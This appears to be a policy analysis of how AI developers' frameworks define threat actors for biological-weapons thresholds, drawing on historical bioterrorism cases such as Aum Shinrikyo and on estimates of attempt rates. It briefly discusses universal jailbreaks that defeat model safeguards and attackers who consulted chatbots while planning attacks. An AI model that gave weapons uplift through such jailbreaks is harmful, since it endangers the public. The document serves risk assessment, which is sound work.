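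In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that system card, Zvi Mowshowitz disputes that the new wording is a "clarification". He argues that it sets a strictly harder threshold to meet and so weakens the policy. He also argues that lacking a star specialist is only one of many barriers, and that a well-funded state might well succeed with a group of second-tier virologists. He doubts that a model must cover the whole process, from design to deployment, to be dangerous.

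Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's threshold now requires the model to do much more, but "strictly" goes too far. The required level of harm has fallen from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it, so a model that could replace a specialist in making a weapon about as severe as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but might not have crossed the old one. The threshold has probably still risen overall, because significant help is much more common than full replacement.

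Anthropic's defence doesn't settle the matter. If every model below the old threshold is also below the new one, the new threshold is at least as hard to cross as the old, which is Mowshowitz's complaint. To show that the two thresholds are equivalent, Anthropic would also have to show that every model below the new threshold is below the old one.

Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Opus 4.8, had not reached the upper threshold because it was limited in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and sorting good hypotheses from bad. These limits are good evidence that the model can't replace a world-leading specialist, but weaker evidence that it couldn't significantly help an expert-backed team, whose experts could supply the judgement themselves.

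The new wording also fits states badly. A state programme that already employs leading specialists does not need a model to replace them, even if the model makes them much faster. Anthropic's policy does mention states under another threshold, which covers AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate top-tier research in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI itself. Under that threshold, Anthropic wants assurance about all users, "including those backed by top-tier states", and about malicious insiders up to the chief executive. But for now, its evaluations under the threshold cover only AI research.

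### Why developers settled on non-experts

In its biosafety brief, the Frontier Model Forum described developers as converging on uplift to non-experts, and the lower thresholds at OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon fit that description. The developers agree on the general kind of person, but not on the person's academic degree, the baseline for measuring uplift or the point at which help becomes significant.

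The main reason for the choice appears to be the number of people who might misuse a model. Anthropic made this unusually clear in May 2025, when it narrowed the range of thieves that its ASL-3 security had to stop. It said the danger at its lower threshold came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, probably after someone had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that broadly defeats the model's safeguards. The few employees capable of stealing the model would add little to that risk. In the sum from the opening section, Anthropic was worried about *n*, the number of actors who try.

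A model's effect is also easiest to see in non-experts. If someone with a basic background could not have made a weapon without the model and now can, the model has plainly made a difference, whereas an expert's improvement is a matter of degree. Science graduates are also much easier to recruit for an uplift trial than world-leading weapons specialists, though ease of recruitment is a poor guide to which actors pose the most danger.

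Evaluators may read "non-expert" too narrowly. OpenAI and Anthropic both include people with some technical education in this category, so a trial that recruited only complete beginners could leave out the group that Chan and colleagues suspect gains more.

### What the law requires

Two sets of rules are now relevant to these definitions, but neither prescribes an actor tier. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

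SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by the help a model gives. For CBRN weapons, this means "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing one, but the law does not specify who receives that assistance. A developer must explain how it sets and assesses its thresholds, but may choose a novice, a team or a state as the recipient.

The Code covers two kinds of CBRN risk, which OpenAI restates in its framework as significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors and significantly increasing the impact they can achieve. This is close to Sandbrink's distinction between wider access and a higher ceiling, and a developer who assessed only novices would have trouble covering both. Two other provisions of the Code come nearer to requiring a profile, because they are hard to meet without writing down who the threat actors are. Signatories undertake to elicit a model's capabilities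 at least as well as realistic misusers could, and to state which threat actors they intend their security measures to stop.

The size of the harm also affects which actors are relevant. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The document OpenAI wrote for regulators covers risks that include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Many more actors could kill 50 people than could kill thousands, so the lower threshold should bring weaker and poorer actors into the assessment. OpenAI nevertheless uses the same novice profile in both documents.

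### Undefined words

Zhang surveyed twelve developers' frameworks and criticized them for relying on words such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" without defining them. A company could then change what it means by such a word between models without outsiders noticing.

Anthropic's footnote addresses this criticism for one actor, and also shows why the criticism matters. "Millions of dollars" would fall in the fourth of Zhang's five financial tiers. A group with that much money and some recent PhDs is probably what Righetti calls a "somewhat capable group", the lowest of his three classes of group. Someone who read only "well-resourced" might have pictured a national laboratory. Anthropic's label for the actor has also changed from "moderately resourced" to "well-resourced", even though the actor's budget has probably fallen, since a state weapons programme of even moderate means is likely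 to spend more than a few million dollars.

Anthropic does not specify a team size, time limit or equipment for its upper actor, or a budget for its lower one. OpenAI specifies none of these for either of its actors.

Developers can reply that a precise definition would be a mistake. Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and that it prefers to ask for a strong overall argument because this leaves flexibility. In 2024 it dropped several fixed testing rules from its policy after finding that specific methods could go out of date as research advanced. A fixed profile could have the same problem. If the framework defined the actor as three people with $1 million, evaluators might ignore a group with less money that had become dangerous in the meantime.

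This is a reasonable argument for revising profiles often and giving ranges, but a much weaker one for leaving profiles out. Anthropic concedes that flexibility allows one party's idea of a good risk assessment to differ greatly from another's. The developer making the judgement also wants to release the model.

The effect of this vagueness depends partly on the burden of proof. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had done so. Under that rule, a vague description of the actor can lead to earlier safeguards, because there is always some definition of "novice" under which the model might help one. If a developer instead waits for positive evidence, the same vagueness delays safeguards.

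The other reply is that precise profiles could be dangerous, because a full threat model might reveal which steps stop most would-be attackers and which ones AI has made easier. Anthropic reserves the right to remove such material from its public risk reports. This concern justifies keeping those details private, but it does little to justify leaving "expert" undefined, since an actor's budget, headcount and level of education don't explain how to make a weapon. Anthropic has published two of the three for its upper actor, apparently without difficulty.

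### Warning levels between the two thresholds

The less capable actor in Anthropic's framework is a science graduate who gets significant help, and the more capable one is a team that uses a model in place of a world-leading specialist. Many actors fall between them, including a competent microbiologist working with a known agent, a group with expert support whose work goes twice as fast, and Mowshowitz's second-tier virologists.

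Anthropic's results for Opus 4.8 already fall partly in this range. Anthropic found that the model might save even experts substantial time, and reported this under the lower threshold, although that threshold describes an actor with only a basic background. Under the upper threshold, it judged that uplift was limited for actors who could not already develop such weapons. It also said it was uncertain how much the model might speed up actors with existing expertise, and neither threshold specifies how to handle that uncertainty.

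One proposal is to add warning levels below the upper threshold, each of which would trigger further testing or a lighter set of safeguards. Anthropic has accepted the principle for automated research, writing that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards might be sensible. For biology, the levels could relax the wording of the present threshold one clause at a time. A first warning might come when a model substantially speeds up a team that has its own experts, and another when it can replace an ordinary specialist, or can replace a leading one for only part of the work.

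The levels would be most useful for deciding which tests to run. Anthropic assessed Opus 4.8's chemical and biological capabilities using only automated evaluations, with no expert red-teaming or uplift trials, because it judged Mythos Preview to be more capable. A warning level for teams with experts could have required sessions with experts, which might have reduced the uncertainty Anthropic reported.

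Warning levels would make assessment harder, because each would need its own actor, baseline and tests. A developer already struggling to tell whether a model has crossed one threshold would have to do so for three or four. Anthropic gave a related objection in March 2025, when it decided not to define each new level in advance because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It also already plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to the most likely routes to novel weapons. Models in this range would therefore have safeguards, which makes warning levels less urgent as a trigger for them. More safeguards can't resolve the uncertainty about experts, but better-chosen tests might.

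## Past terrorist and lone-actor weapons attempts as calibration data

The novices, science graduates and well-resourced teams in developers' frameworks are hypothetical. The closest thing to data about real actors is the record of attempts by non-state actors to get or use biological or chemical weapons. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a set of biology tests that major AI companies use, advises evaluators to base their threat models partly on these attempts.

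For each past weapons attempt, an evaluator would like to know who tried, how they had trained, how many people helped, what they spent, how long they kept going and, most usefully, what stopped them. A test of laboratory troubleshooting measures something important if most attempts failed because nobody could get an experiment to work. But if most failed because someone disclosed the plot, a model could be superb at troubleshooting and change very little. Evaluators also use these cases to estimate how often people try and how often they succeed, which is much harder.

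### What the incident databases count

The best-known collection of case histories is *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, by W. Seth Carus of the US National Defense University, first issued in 1998. According to Righetti, it has 14 twentieth-century cases in which terrorists were interested in a biological weapon, and in eight of them (57%) they acquired an agent. However, acquiring an agent is only an early step toward harming anyone with it.

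The University of Maryland's database of CBRN events is much larger. It grew out of an earlier one called POICN (Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-State Actors). Righetti took these counts from the 2024 version:

| Attempts to obtain a CBRN weapon | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 581 | 263 | 45% |
| By individuals | 82 | 21 | 26% |
| Involving biological agents | 130 | 26 | 20% |
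| By individuals, involving biological agents | 48 | 10 | 21% |

Excluding the biological cases, 237 of 451 attempts (53%) succeeded, so biological agents do look harder to get than other weapons. Individuals succeeded less often than everyone else with non-biological weapons (32% against 54%), as one would expect if organization helps. With biological agents, though, individuals succeeded about as often as everyone else (21% against 20%).

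These data do not establish that working in a group gives no advantage in biology. Ten successes in 48 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 34%, and individuals may have attempted easier things. An attempt to get a small amount of a plant toxin and an attempt to build an arsenal count equally in the data.

The count also depends heavily on the filter. For a different purpose, Righetti reports that the same database has 13 instances of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and that about half of these people seem to have had a science or engineering degree. Any historical success rate therefore depends on several choices about which cases to include in the denominator.

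The Global Terrorism Database, also from Maryland, covers terrorism of every kind since 1970 and is mainly useful for comparison. Only 25% of its attacks in Europe and 11% in the United States killed anyone. Righetti reads these figures as a sign of fairly poor planning, though some attackers don't mean to kill.

In two studies of lone attackers in general, between a fifth and a quarter gave away specific details of their plans. In another, lone attackers averaged 1,900 days between their first preparations and their arrest, compared with 370 days for groups. A profile that allows a lone actor only a few weeks to prepare may therefore be too strict.

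### Aum Shinrikyo's people and money

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, had the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme yet discovered and also killed people with a chemical weapon. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) is the fullest account of the cult, and draws on interviews with former members in prison, some of whom had been sentenced to death.

Shoko Asahara founded Aum Shinrikyo as a yoga studio in 1984. It had about 1,300 members in 1987, 4,000 at the end of 1989, and 10,000 in Japan by 1995. Very few of them knowingly worked on weapons. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that about a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks, while ordinary followers staffed the production sites, often probably without knowing what the sites were for. On Zhang's grid, the cult would be in the top tier for organizational capacity, but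 the people who did the work would be in the second or third.

Several of those people had good scientific educations. Danzig and colleagues give short biographies of the leaders:

- Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had studied at an agricultural and veterinary university and then done graduate research on viruses at Kyoto University.
- Masami Tsuchiya, the chief chemist, had a master's degree in chemistry.
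- Hideo Murai, who headed the cult's "science ministry", had studied physics and worked in research at a steel company.
- Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's personal doctor, had qualified in medicine in 1988 and joined the cult full-time after about a year in practice.

Aum was not limited by money. Righetti cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million in today's prices on weapons of mass destruction, out of a fortune of $500 million to $2 billion. That puts its budget well within Zhang's top financial tier.

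### Five years of attempts

In February 1990, Shoko Asahara and other members of Aum Shinrikyo ran for the Japanese parliament. The campaign cost about $7 million, and Asahara received 1,783 votes. He then ordered his followers to obtain a biological weapon, and that spring they tried to use one against targets that included two US naval bases, an airport and the parliament. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities didn't notice the attempts.

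That autumn the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police knew nothing about the weapons, but the cult expected a raid and dismantled its facilities. Asahara revived the biological programme in 1992. The cult carried out more attacks in 1993 and again harmed nobody, as far as anyone knows.

The chemical programme got much further. Aum released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The article describes the launch of Danzig's study at CNAS.

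This was still well short of what the cult wanted. In the first edition of their study, Danzig and colleagues thought that Aum had made a small amount of sarin by its mass-production method. After further interviews, they concluded that all the sarin came from laboratory work and that the purpose-built factory never produced any. Nakagawa believed that the cult would have achieved mass production within a few more years.

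### Why the chemists got further than the biologists

Danzig's main explanation is practical experience. At the launch, he said that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", while a suitably trained chemist can follow a recipe. Endo had trained on viruses, but the programme worked with bacteria. For part of the time, a physicist ran production under him.

Endo had graduate training in the life sciences, but in a field adjacent to the one he needed. This mismatch seems to have mattered more than tens of millions of dollars in funding. An evaluator filling in a form could easily miss it, because "graduate training in the life sciences" is accurate and suggests a dangerous person.

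Danzig and colleagues conclude more generally that chemical weapons are probably easier for terrorists to acquire than biological ones. They are probably right, but Aum's case alone is not enough evidence, because its two programmes also differed in staff. Tsuchiya, who worked on the chemical weapons, had studied the subject, while Endo, who worked on the biological ones, was outside his field. A cult with a good bacteriologist and no chemist might have done better with biological weapons.

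The cult also hindered its own work. Restricting projects to leaders kept them secret but excluded followers and outsiders who might have had the right skills. The hierarchy could provide money and buildings immediately, but it gave control to people who were badly placed to judge the work. Some leaders exaggerated their projects' progress to please Asahara. Although police pressure was remarkably light, fear of a raid led the cult to shelve its programmes several times.

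Aum's biological programme faced so many obstacles that it may be a mistake to ask which one stopped it. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had an organism capable of doing harm. If it had, he expects it would have struggled to grow the organism, avoid infecting its own members, and then spread it. The programme would probably still have failed with any one of these obstacles removed. A model that helps with a single step may therefore add less risk than its score on that step suggests, at least for a group as muddled as Aum.

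The evidence has a large gap because Endo, the person best able to explain why the biological programme failed, never gave the researchers an interview. Their account of the programme depends mostly on colleagues who saw parts of his work and recalled it some fifteen years later. The interviews lasted an hour at most, the prison did not allow recording, and only two of the researchers spoke Japanese.

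### Smaller groups and lone attempts

The Rajneeshees, a religious commune in Oregon, gave 751 people food poisoning in 1984. Nobody died, and the group mainly wanted people to be too sick to vote in a local election. A nurse was central to the plot.

The US 9/11 Commission reported that Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a biology degree from a California university, spent several months in 2001 working on anthrax for al-Qaeda at a laboratory in Afghanistan. The programme produced no known weapon before the invasion that autumn. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and Islamic State both directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person, so neither case is much evidence of how a determined group would fare with an epidemic disease.

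In 2018, a man in Cologne with no known scientific training produced ricin, a poison, at home. Police arrested him before he used it, and German courts later convicted him and his wife. In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat announced that they had arrested a doctor and two other men, and alleged that the doctor had been preparing ricin for a terrorist attack.

| Actor | Relevant training | People and resources | Result |
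|---|---|---|---|
| Aum, biological programme, 1990–93 | Graduate research on viruses, for work on bacteria | About a dozen leaders, with a share of roughly $60 million | No known injuries |
| Aum, chemical programme, to 1995 | Master's degree in chemistry | The same leaders and funds | 20 deaths, thousands ill |
| Rajneeshees, 1984 | Nursing | A few leaders of a wealthy commune | 751 ill, no deaths |
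| Al-Qaeda, to 2001 | Degree in biology | An international organization and a laboratory | No known weapon |
| Cologne, 2018 | None known | A married couple at home | Some ricin, arrests before use |
| Gujarat, 2025 (alleged) | Medical degree | One doctor, two other men arrested | Arrest before use |

The harm an actor causes depends on their ambition as well as their capability. The Rajneeshees injured far more people than al-Qaeda's biological programme did, despite having less relevant training, because they attempted something much easier. A profile calibrated on results alone will therefore overrate the capability of actors with modest aims.

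Attackers have also started consulting chatbots. Las Vegas police said that the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in January 2025 used ChatGPT while planning the attack. US investigators said that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May looked up information on explosives with an AI chat program. Both cases involved conventional explosives, and neither is evidence of uplift. The Las Vegas attacker was serving in the US Army's special forces, so he presumably had considerable skill already, and investigators can't tell from a chat log what the chatbot added.

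### The attempts nobody knows about

Health officials at first blamed the Oregon outbreak on restaurant workers. They learned that the commune was responsible about a year later, after its leaders had fallen out. Aum's biological attacks also went undetected at the time. Neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings in 1993, and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. If Aum had quietly broken up in 1994, its biological programme, the most extensive known from any non-state group, might never have been discovered.

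Failed attempts are easy to miss too. The Global Terrorism Database may leave out plots that police foiled or plotters abandoned. Righetti found about eight publicly known ricin incidents in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some of the specialists he interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year had such intentions, at least thirty times that rate.

If the databases miss many failures, people try more often than the counts suggest and succeed less often per attempt. If they miss people who acquired a weapon and never used it, the estimated success rate is too low. Righetti suspects that missed failures are more common, because successes are easier to see. That seems likely for attacks, but someone who makes a weapon and keeps it hidden is about as hard to see as someone who gives up.

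The cases are also old. Much of the evidence that laboratory skill is a barrier comes from programmes of the 1980s and 1990s, and Righetti reports the counterargument that methods have since become simpler and training easier to find. Endo had no online courses or instructional videos. Even without AI, a novice today would start from a higher baseline than one in 1990, so the old failure rates probably overstate the current difficulty, though nobody knows by how much.

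### What fifty quiet years can rule out

No individual or small group is known to have started an epidemic, which Righetti defines as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Arithmetically, this is not strong evidence that the risk is tiny.

Suppose that the chance of such an attack is the same every year, *p*, and that the years are independent. The chance of *n* years without an attack is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with *n* quiet years at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so

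*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, fifty years without an attack give a 95% upper limit of about 3/50, or 6% a year (the exact figure is 5.8%). Righetti's estimate for a world without AI help is 0.15% a year, with a range from 0.02% to 1.4%. The historical limit is forty times his central estimate, and it would take 2,000 years without an attack to lower it to that estimate.

| True rate per year | Chance of no attack in 50 years |
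|---|---|
| 0.15% | 93% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 6% | 5% |

The middle row is close to Righetti's estimate for a world in which AI coaches people through the laboratory work and the planning. Fifty years without an attack is only about one and a half times as likely at his lower rate as at his higher one. That is weaker evidence than getting heads on a single toss when deciding whether a coin is two-headed or fair, since heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin.

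Waiting for new data won't help much either. If a model raised the annual chance of an attack from 0.15% to 1% tomorrow, there would still be a 90% chance of no attack in the next ten years.

The historical record is stronger evidence against alarming forecasts. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after Aum Shinrikyo's attacks, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a CBRN weapon within five or ten years. No such attack followed. If the chance of one had been 50% in every five years, the probability of 25 years without one would have been about 3%. If the chance had been 50% in every ten years, that probability would have been about 18%, which is too high to rule out the forecast.

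All of this assumes a steady rate, but the rate of terrorist attacks varies. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West went from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s. If attempts come in waves, fifty years without an attack might include only one or two periods in which an attack was at all likely, and would rule out even less than under a steady rate.

An estimate like 0.15% comes mostly from judgement about the separate steps, such as how many people have the skills, how many of those would try, and how often a release would spread. Historical cases inform some of these judgements but can't be used to check the final estimate.

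### High barriers or few competent attempts

People draw two different lessons from the same cases. One is that the barriers are high. Aum had money, dedicated staff, strong motivation and years to work, yet its efforts to make biological weapons failed completely. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* concludes that a deadly biological attack may be much harder than sometimes claimed. Asahara came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were meant to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

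The other reading is that few competent people have tried. Bleek thinks that Aum's failures owed as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and that a later group might be less inept. The cult also kept trying after each failure, and eventually succeeded with chemical weapons. Danzig and colleagues call such failures "less a source of comfort than a warning" (summary reprinted in Wittes 2011, *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*). Nobody in the table was a biologist working on the kind of organism they knew best. The government anthrax researcher whom the FBI held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters apparently was, and those letters killed people.

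The two readings are compatible, and the record isn't enough to determine how much weight each deserves. An absence of attacks limits the product of the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds, but it is almost no evidence about either factor alone. Rose Hadshar, whose case database Righetti uses, found only about two science graduates in the record who might have sought an epidemic agent if they could. Even if both had tried and failed, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 78% at the same level of confidence.

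The difference matters a great deal once AI comes in. Take two imaginary worlds, each with Righetti's baseline of 0.15% a year. In the first, somebody makes a serious attempt every two years and succeeds 0.3% of the time. In the second, somebody tries once a century and succeeds 15% of the time. Now add a model that raises the chance of success by ten percentage points. The risk in the first world goes from 0.15% to about 5% a year, and in the second it goes to 0.25%. (If the model instead doubled everyone's chance of success, both worlds would end up at 0.3%.)

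High barriers are less reassuring than they sound. If many people want to build such weapons and mainly lack the skill, a tool that supplies skill is more dangerous than it would be if hardly anyone wanted to try. If few people want to try, a chatbot would add less danger, but experts may already have the skill.

Aum fits the first reading fairly well, and trained specialists seem to fit the second. A single historical success rate for all actors will therefore be wrong for at least one group. It would be better to use a separate rate for each tier and run the estimate with both a high and a low number of attempts. If the conclusion changes between the two, it depends on how many people want to make such an attempt, and more careful testing of the model won't settle it.

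## The gap between wanting mass harm and being able to cause it

Zhang's six attributes cover only the ability to cause mass deaths, so they don't help estimate how many people want to. A common view is that most people who want mass casualties lack the skill to cause them, and that people with the skill almost never want to. If that gap between desire and skill has kept the world fairly safe, a model that supplies skill could close it.

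Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised this worry in a January 2026 essay. In the extracts in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he describes most individual attackers as disturbed and unpredictable, and suggests that the unskilled ones might have gained the most from AI that made mass killing easier. He also accepts that many terrorists are fairly well educated, which fits the common view less well.

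### Why the overlap matters

In a hypothetical country of 100 million adults, 100,000 could make a biological weapon if they tried, and 100 want one. If skill and intent are independent, the expected number of people with both is 100,000 × 100 ÷ 100 million, or 0.1. The number is higher if skilled people are more likely than others to want the weapon, and lower if they are less likely. Now suppose an AI model gives this skill to another 900,000 people, chosen at random from those who lack it.

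| Skilled people's intent, compared with others' | People with both, before AI | People with both, after AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times rarer (negative correlation) | 0.01 | 0.91 | 91-fold |
| Equally common (independence) | 0.1 | 1.0 | Tenfold |
| Ten times commoner (positive correlation) | 1.0 | 1.9 | About twofold |

The model adds about 0.9 people in every row, because nearly everyone who wants the weapon starts out unskilled. The correlation mostly affects how safe the country was beforehand. If the correlation is negative, a long quiet period offers little reassurance, because the people AI makes capable are more dangerous than those who were already capable. With a positive correlation, the most dangerous people were already capable during the quiet period.

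The common view is also compatible with all three rows. Even in the bottom row, 99 of the 100 people who want the weapon lack the skill, and only one of the 100,000 skilled people wants it. So the fact that most would-be mass killers are incompetent doesn't show that skill and intent are negatively correlated.

It is probably too optimistic to assume that the newly capable people are a random sample, because people who want a weapon are the ones who will ask for help with it. If the model could make anyone who asked persistently capable, the overlap between people who want a weapon and people who are capable of making one could approach all 100.

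### Education and violent intent

The best-known evidence of a positive correlation between intent and capability concerns engineers. Gambetta and Hertog (2009), in *Why are there so many engineers among Islamic radicals?*, found that people with an engineering education were three to four times more common among violent Islamists than their share of university students in Islamic countries would predict. Their sample was a list of 404 members of violent groups in the Muslim world, and they acknowledge that it isn't fully representative.

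The link between technical education and terrorism varies by ideology, so a single correlation for all terrorists would hide differences between groups. Gambetta and Hertog report in *Engineers of Jihad* that engineers are virtually absent from violent left-wing groups, and present but not overrepresented among right-wing extremists. Graduates in science and medicine are overrepresented in Islamist movements in the Muslim world but not in the newer Western groups.

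According to IMechE, a professional body for mechanical engineers, the research found no evidence that groups recruit engineers to build bombs. Gambetta and Hertog favour an explanation that combines mindset with relative deprivation, meaning that engineers in the Islamic world did worse than they had reason to expect. Engineering is very different from laboratory biology, so the finding is better evidence that technical education does not keep people out of violence than it is for any particular rate of violence among biologists.

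Research on mass killers is less informative about skill. Righetti cites a database of serial killers whose average IQ was 94.5, slightly below the US average of 98. The database omits killers who avoided capture, and wanting to kill several people one at a time is quite different from wanting to cause an epidemic.

Righetti draws on a 2018 study in which Torres looked at beliefs that, in extreme form, could justify killing on that scale. These include apocalyptic religion, hatred of humanity and radical environmentalism. Of the 15 people and groups Torres described, Righetti considers only about three close to epidemic terrorism: Ted Kaczynski, a former professor who sent mail bombs; Aum's Seiichi Endo; and Eric Harris, a school shooter who wrote about hating humanity. He adds Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher suspected of the 2001 letters.

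Three of those four had advanced scientific training, but four hand-picked cases can't establish a correlation. Researchers are also more likely to see a potential bioterrorist in a scientist who kills people than in a labourer who does. Ivins is also a poor example of someone seeking mass harm, since his suspected motive was to win support for his vaccine research.

### Why attackers usually choose simpler weapons

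Most people who want to kill don't consider a biological weapon. By one count that Righetti cites, biological terrorism killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, including five in the anthrax letter attacks. Ackerman and Pinson found in 2013 that lone actors interested in unconventional weapons typically pursue simpler plots. Many terrorists want attention for a cause, and a bombing or an assassination is easier and probably works better. Even al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for the September 11 attacks because of its scale and complexity.

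An infectious disease may also kill people on the attacker's own side. This risk should deter organizations more than individuals, who have fewer allies to protect. Amodei worries that advances in biology could make attacks more selective. If they do, the risk might deter organizations less.

Scholars disagree about how well past terrorism predicts future terrorism. The biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz has warned that cognitive biases, such as judging an event's likelihood by how easily examples come to mind, distort forecasts of unconventional terrorism. Some attackers might also want an unprecedented weapon for its shock value. COVID-19 was a partial test of this because it showed everyone what an epidemic can do. It doesn't seem to have increased interest in biological weapons within al-Qaeda or Islamic State, but lone attackers may have reacted differently.

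### How Righetti estimates the attempt rate

Righetti needed a number for intent. He distinguishes people who would tell a survey that a pandemic would be good, people who would press a button to cause one, and people who would take practical steps to build a pathogen. Only those in the last group count, and only if they put in at least a month of serious effort in a given year. His central estimates, each with a 90% interval, are:

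- 0.3 per million people a year for PhDs in laboratory biology (0.03 to 3)
- 0.03 per million for people with bachelor's degrees in STEM subjects (0.003 to 0.3)
- 0.01 per million for everyone else (0.003 to 0.3)

He had no direct data on epidemic terrorism, so he compared it with *reference classes*, which are kinds of rare events that people have counted. The rates below are from his appendix, converted to a common unit.

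| Reference class | Rate per million people a year | Righetti's use of it |
|---|---|---|
| People pursuing biological agents other than toxins, 1993–2024 | 0.01 | Near his best guess |
| Plots to assassinate a US president since 1945 | 0.0025 | Near his best guess |
| US public mass shootings, 1976–2018 | 0.015 | At least ten times too high |
| Commercial pilots who crashed their planes deliberately, 1970–2024 | 0.3 | At least ten times too high |
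| US adults acting violently on relevant extreme beliefs | About 0.0005 | Probably too low |
| Survey of specialists and forecasters | 0.1 for non-experts, 10 for experts | Too high |

The top row starts from the 13 cases in the University of Maryland's database. Righetti attributed half of them to a population of about 21 million graduates, although the education of about half the people in these cases is unknown. Over 30 years, that gives 6.5 ÷ (21 million × 30), or about one in 100 million graduates a year.

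In his estimate based on beliefs, Righetti used the sizes of online communities to guess that about 450,000 Americans hold views that could justify an epidemic. He assumed that 2% to 8% of them support a violent version, and allowed for more extreme beliefs attracting more violent people. He based the rate at which extremists act on jihadists, the far right and environmental activists, and assumed that 10% to 50% of attempts would involve a pandemic. The result is about one such attempt by an American adult every ten years. The estimate leaves out people with no ideology, but it also counts members of internet forums as believers, and Righetti acknowledges that some of them are joking.

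The survey included 46 specialists and 22 people with strong forecasting records. Their answers put the rate for experts at about a hundred times the rate for non-experts. Righetti found some answers absurdly high (two people said one in a thousand) and gave the survey less weight than the reference classes.

He gives PhDs a higher rate because laboratory biologists are more likely to think of the option and, since they are more likely to succeed, more likely to try it. These reasons are sensible, but the size of the gap is a judgement, and none of the reference classes measures intent among biologists.

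Righetti's rates look too high overall. In his main text, he puts the rate of presidential plots at 32 per 400 million person-years, or 0.08 per million. But his appendix lists 32 plots among about 175 million adults over nearly eight decades, which is about one per 400 million person-years, around thirty times lower. The appendix also ends with an average of one in a billion for a given person, or 0.001 per million, which is a thirtieth of the rate he adopts for STEM graduates and below the lower bound of that rate's interval.

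His rates also fit badly with his own comparisons. He thinks epidemic terrorism is more than ten times rarer than mass shootings, yet his rate for STEM graduates is twice the rate of public mass shootings in the United States. Part of the difference may be justified, because his rate includes people who give up after a month, while the shooting rate counts only completed attacks. Many foiled plots also go unrecorded, because US state and local police are not required to report them.

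However, multiplying his rates by the number of people in each group gives between two and three serious attempts a year worldwide, but several specialists he interviewed thought such attempts might happen once in a generation. If all three rates were thirty times lower, his estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic without AI help would fall from 0.15% to 0.005%. Lowering all three rates by the same factor would not change the ratios between the groups, though, and those ratios matter more than the level of the rates for choosing which actor to test.

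### Why two of the rates double

In Righetti's scenario with AI help, the rate for STEM graduates rises from 0.03 to 0.06 per million and the rate for everyone else from 0.01 to 0.02. He reasons that more people may be willing to try if they know that AI makes success much more likely. He keeps the rate for PhDs at 0.3, although he assumes that their chance of success in the laboratory doubles.

The factor of two doesn't come from the historical data. It accompanies an elevenfold rise in STEM graduates' chance of laboratory success, from 1% to 11%, so the assumed response to that rise is fairly weak. But the effects of skill and intent multiply. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only this group's laboratory success rises, to about 10%, and below 33,000 if only its attempt rate rises, to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

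### Which actor to test

Most attackers with AI would probably still choose guns and vehicles, but Righetti's rates already exclude them, because they count only people who would work on an epidemic weapon for a month. If AI persuaded nobody to switch, the doubling would be wrong, but the rise in success would remain. Multiplying his central figures then gives an annual chance of an epidemic of about 0.7% instead of 1%, still several times his estimate without AI. Evaluators who doubt that AI would make attackers switch should model someone already committed to a biological weapon and give less weight to the ordinary violent person. They should also test whether an AI model helps with conventional attacks.

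If more people attempt attacks when weapons are easier to make, the priority shifts to science graduates and novices, whose prospects would change most. Righetti contrasts a weapon that takes a year and has a 1% chance of success with one that takes three months and has a 20% chance. People's beliefs about their chances would then matter as well as their abilities. An uplift trial could ask participants, before and after using the model, how likely they think they are to succeed and how long they would keep trying. An encouraging but unhelpful model might increase attempts without increasing skill. Publicity could have a similar effect, as some studies suggest it does for suicides and shootings.

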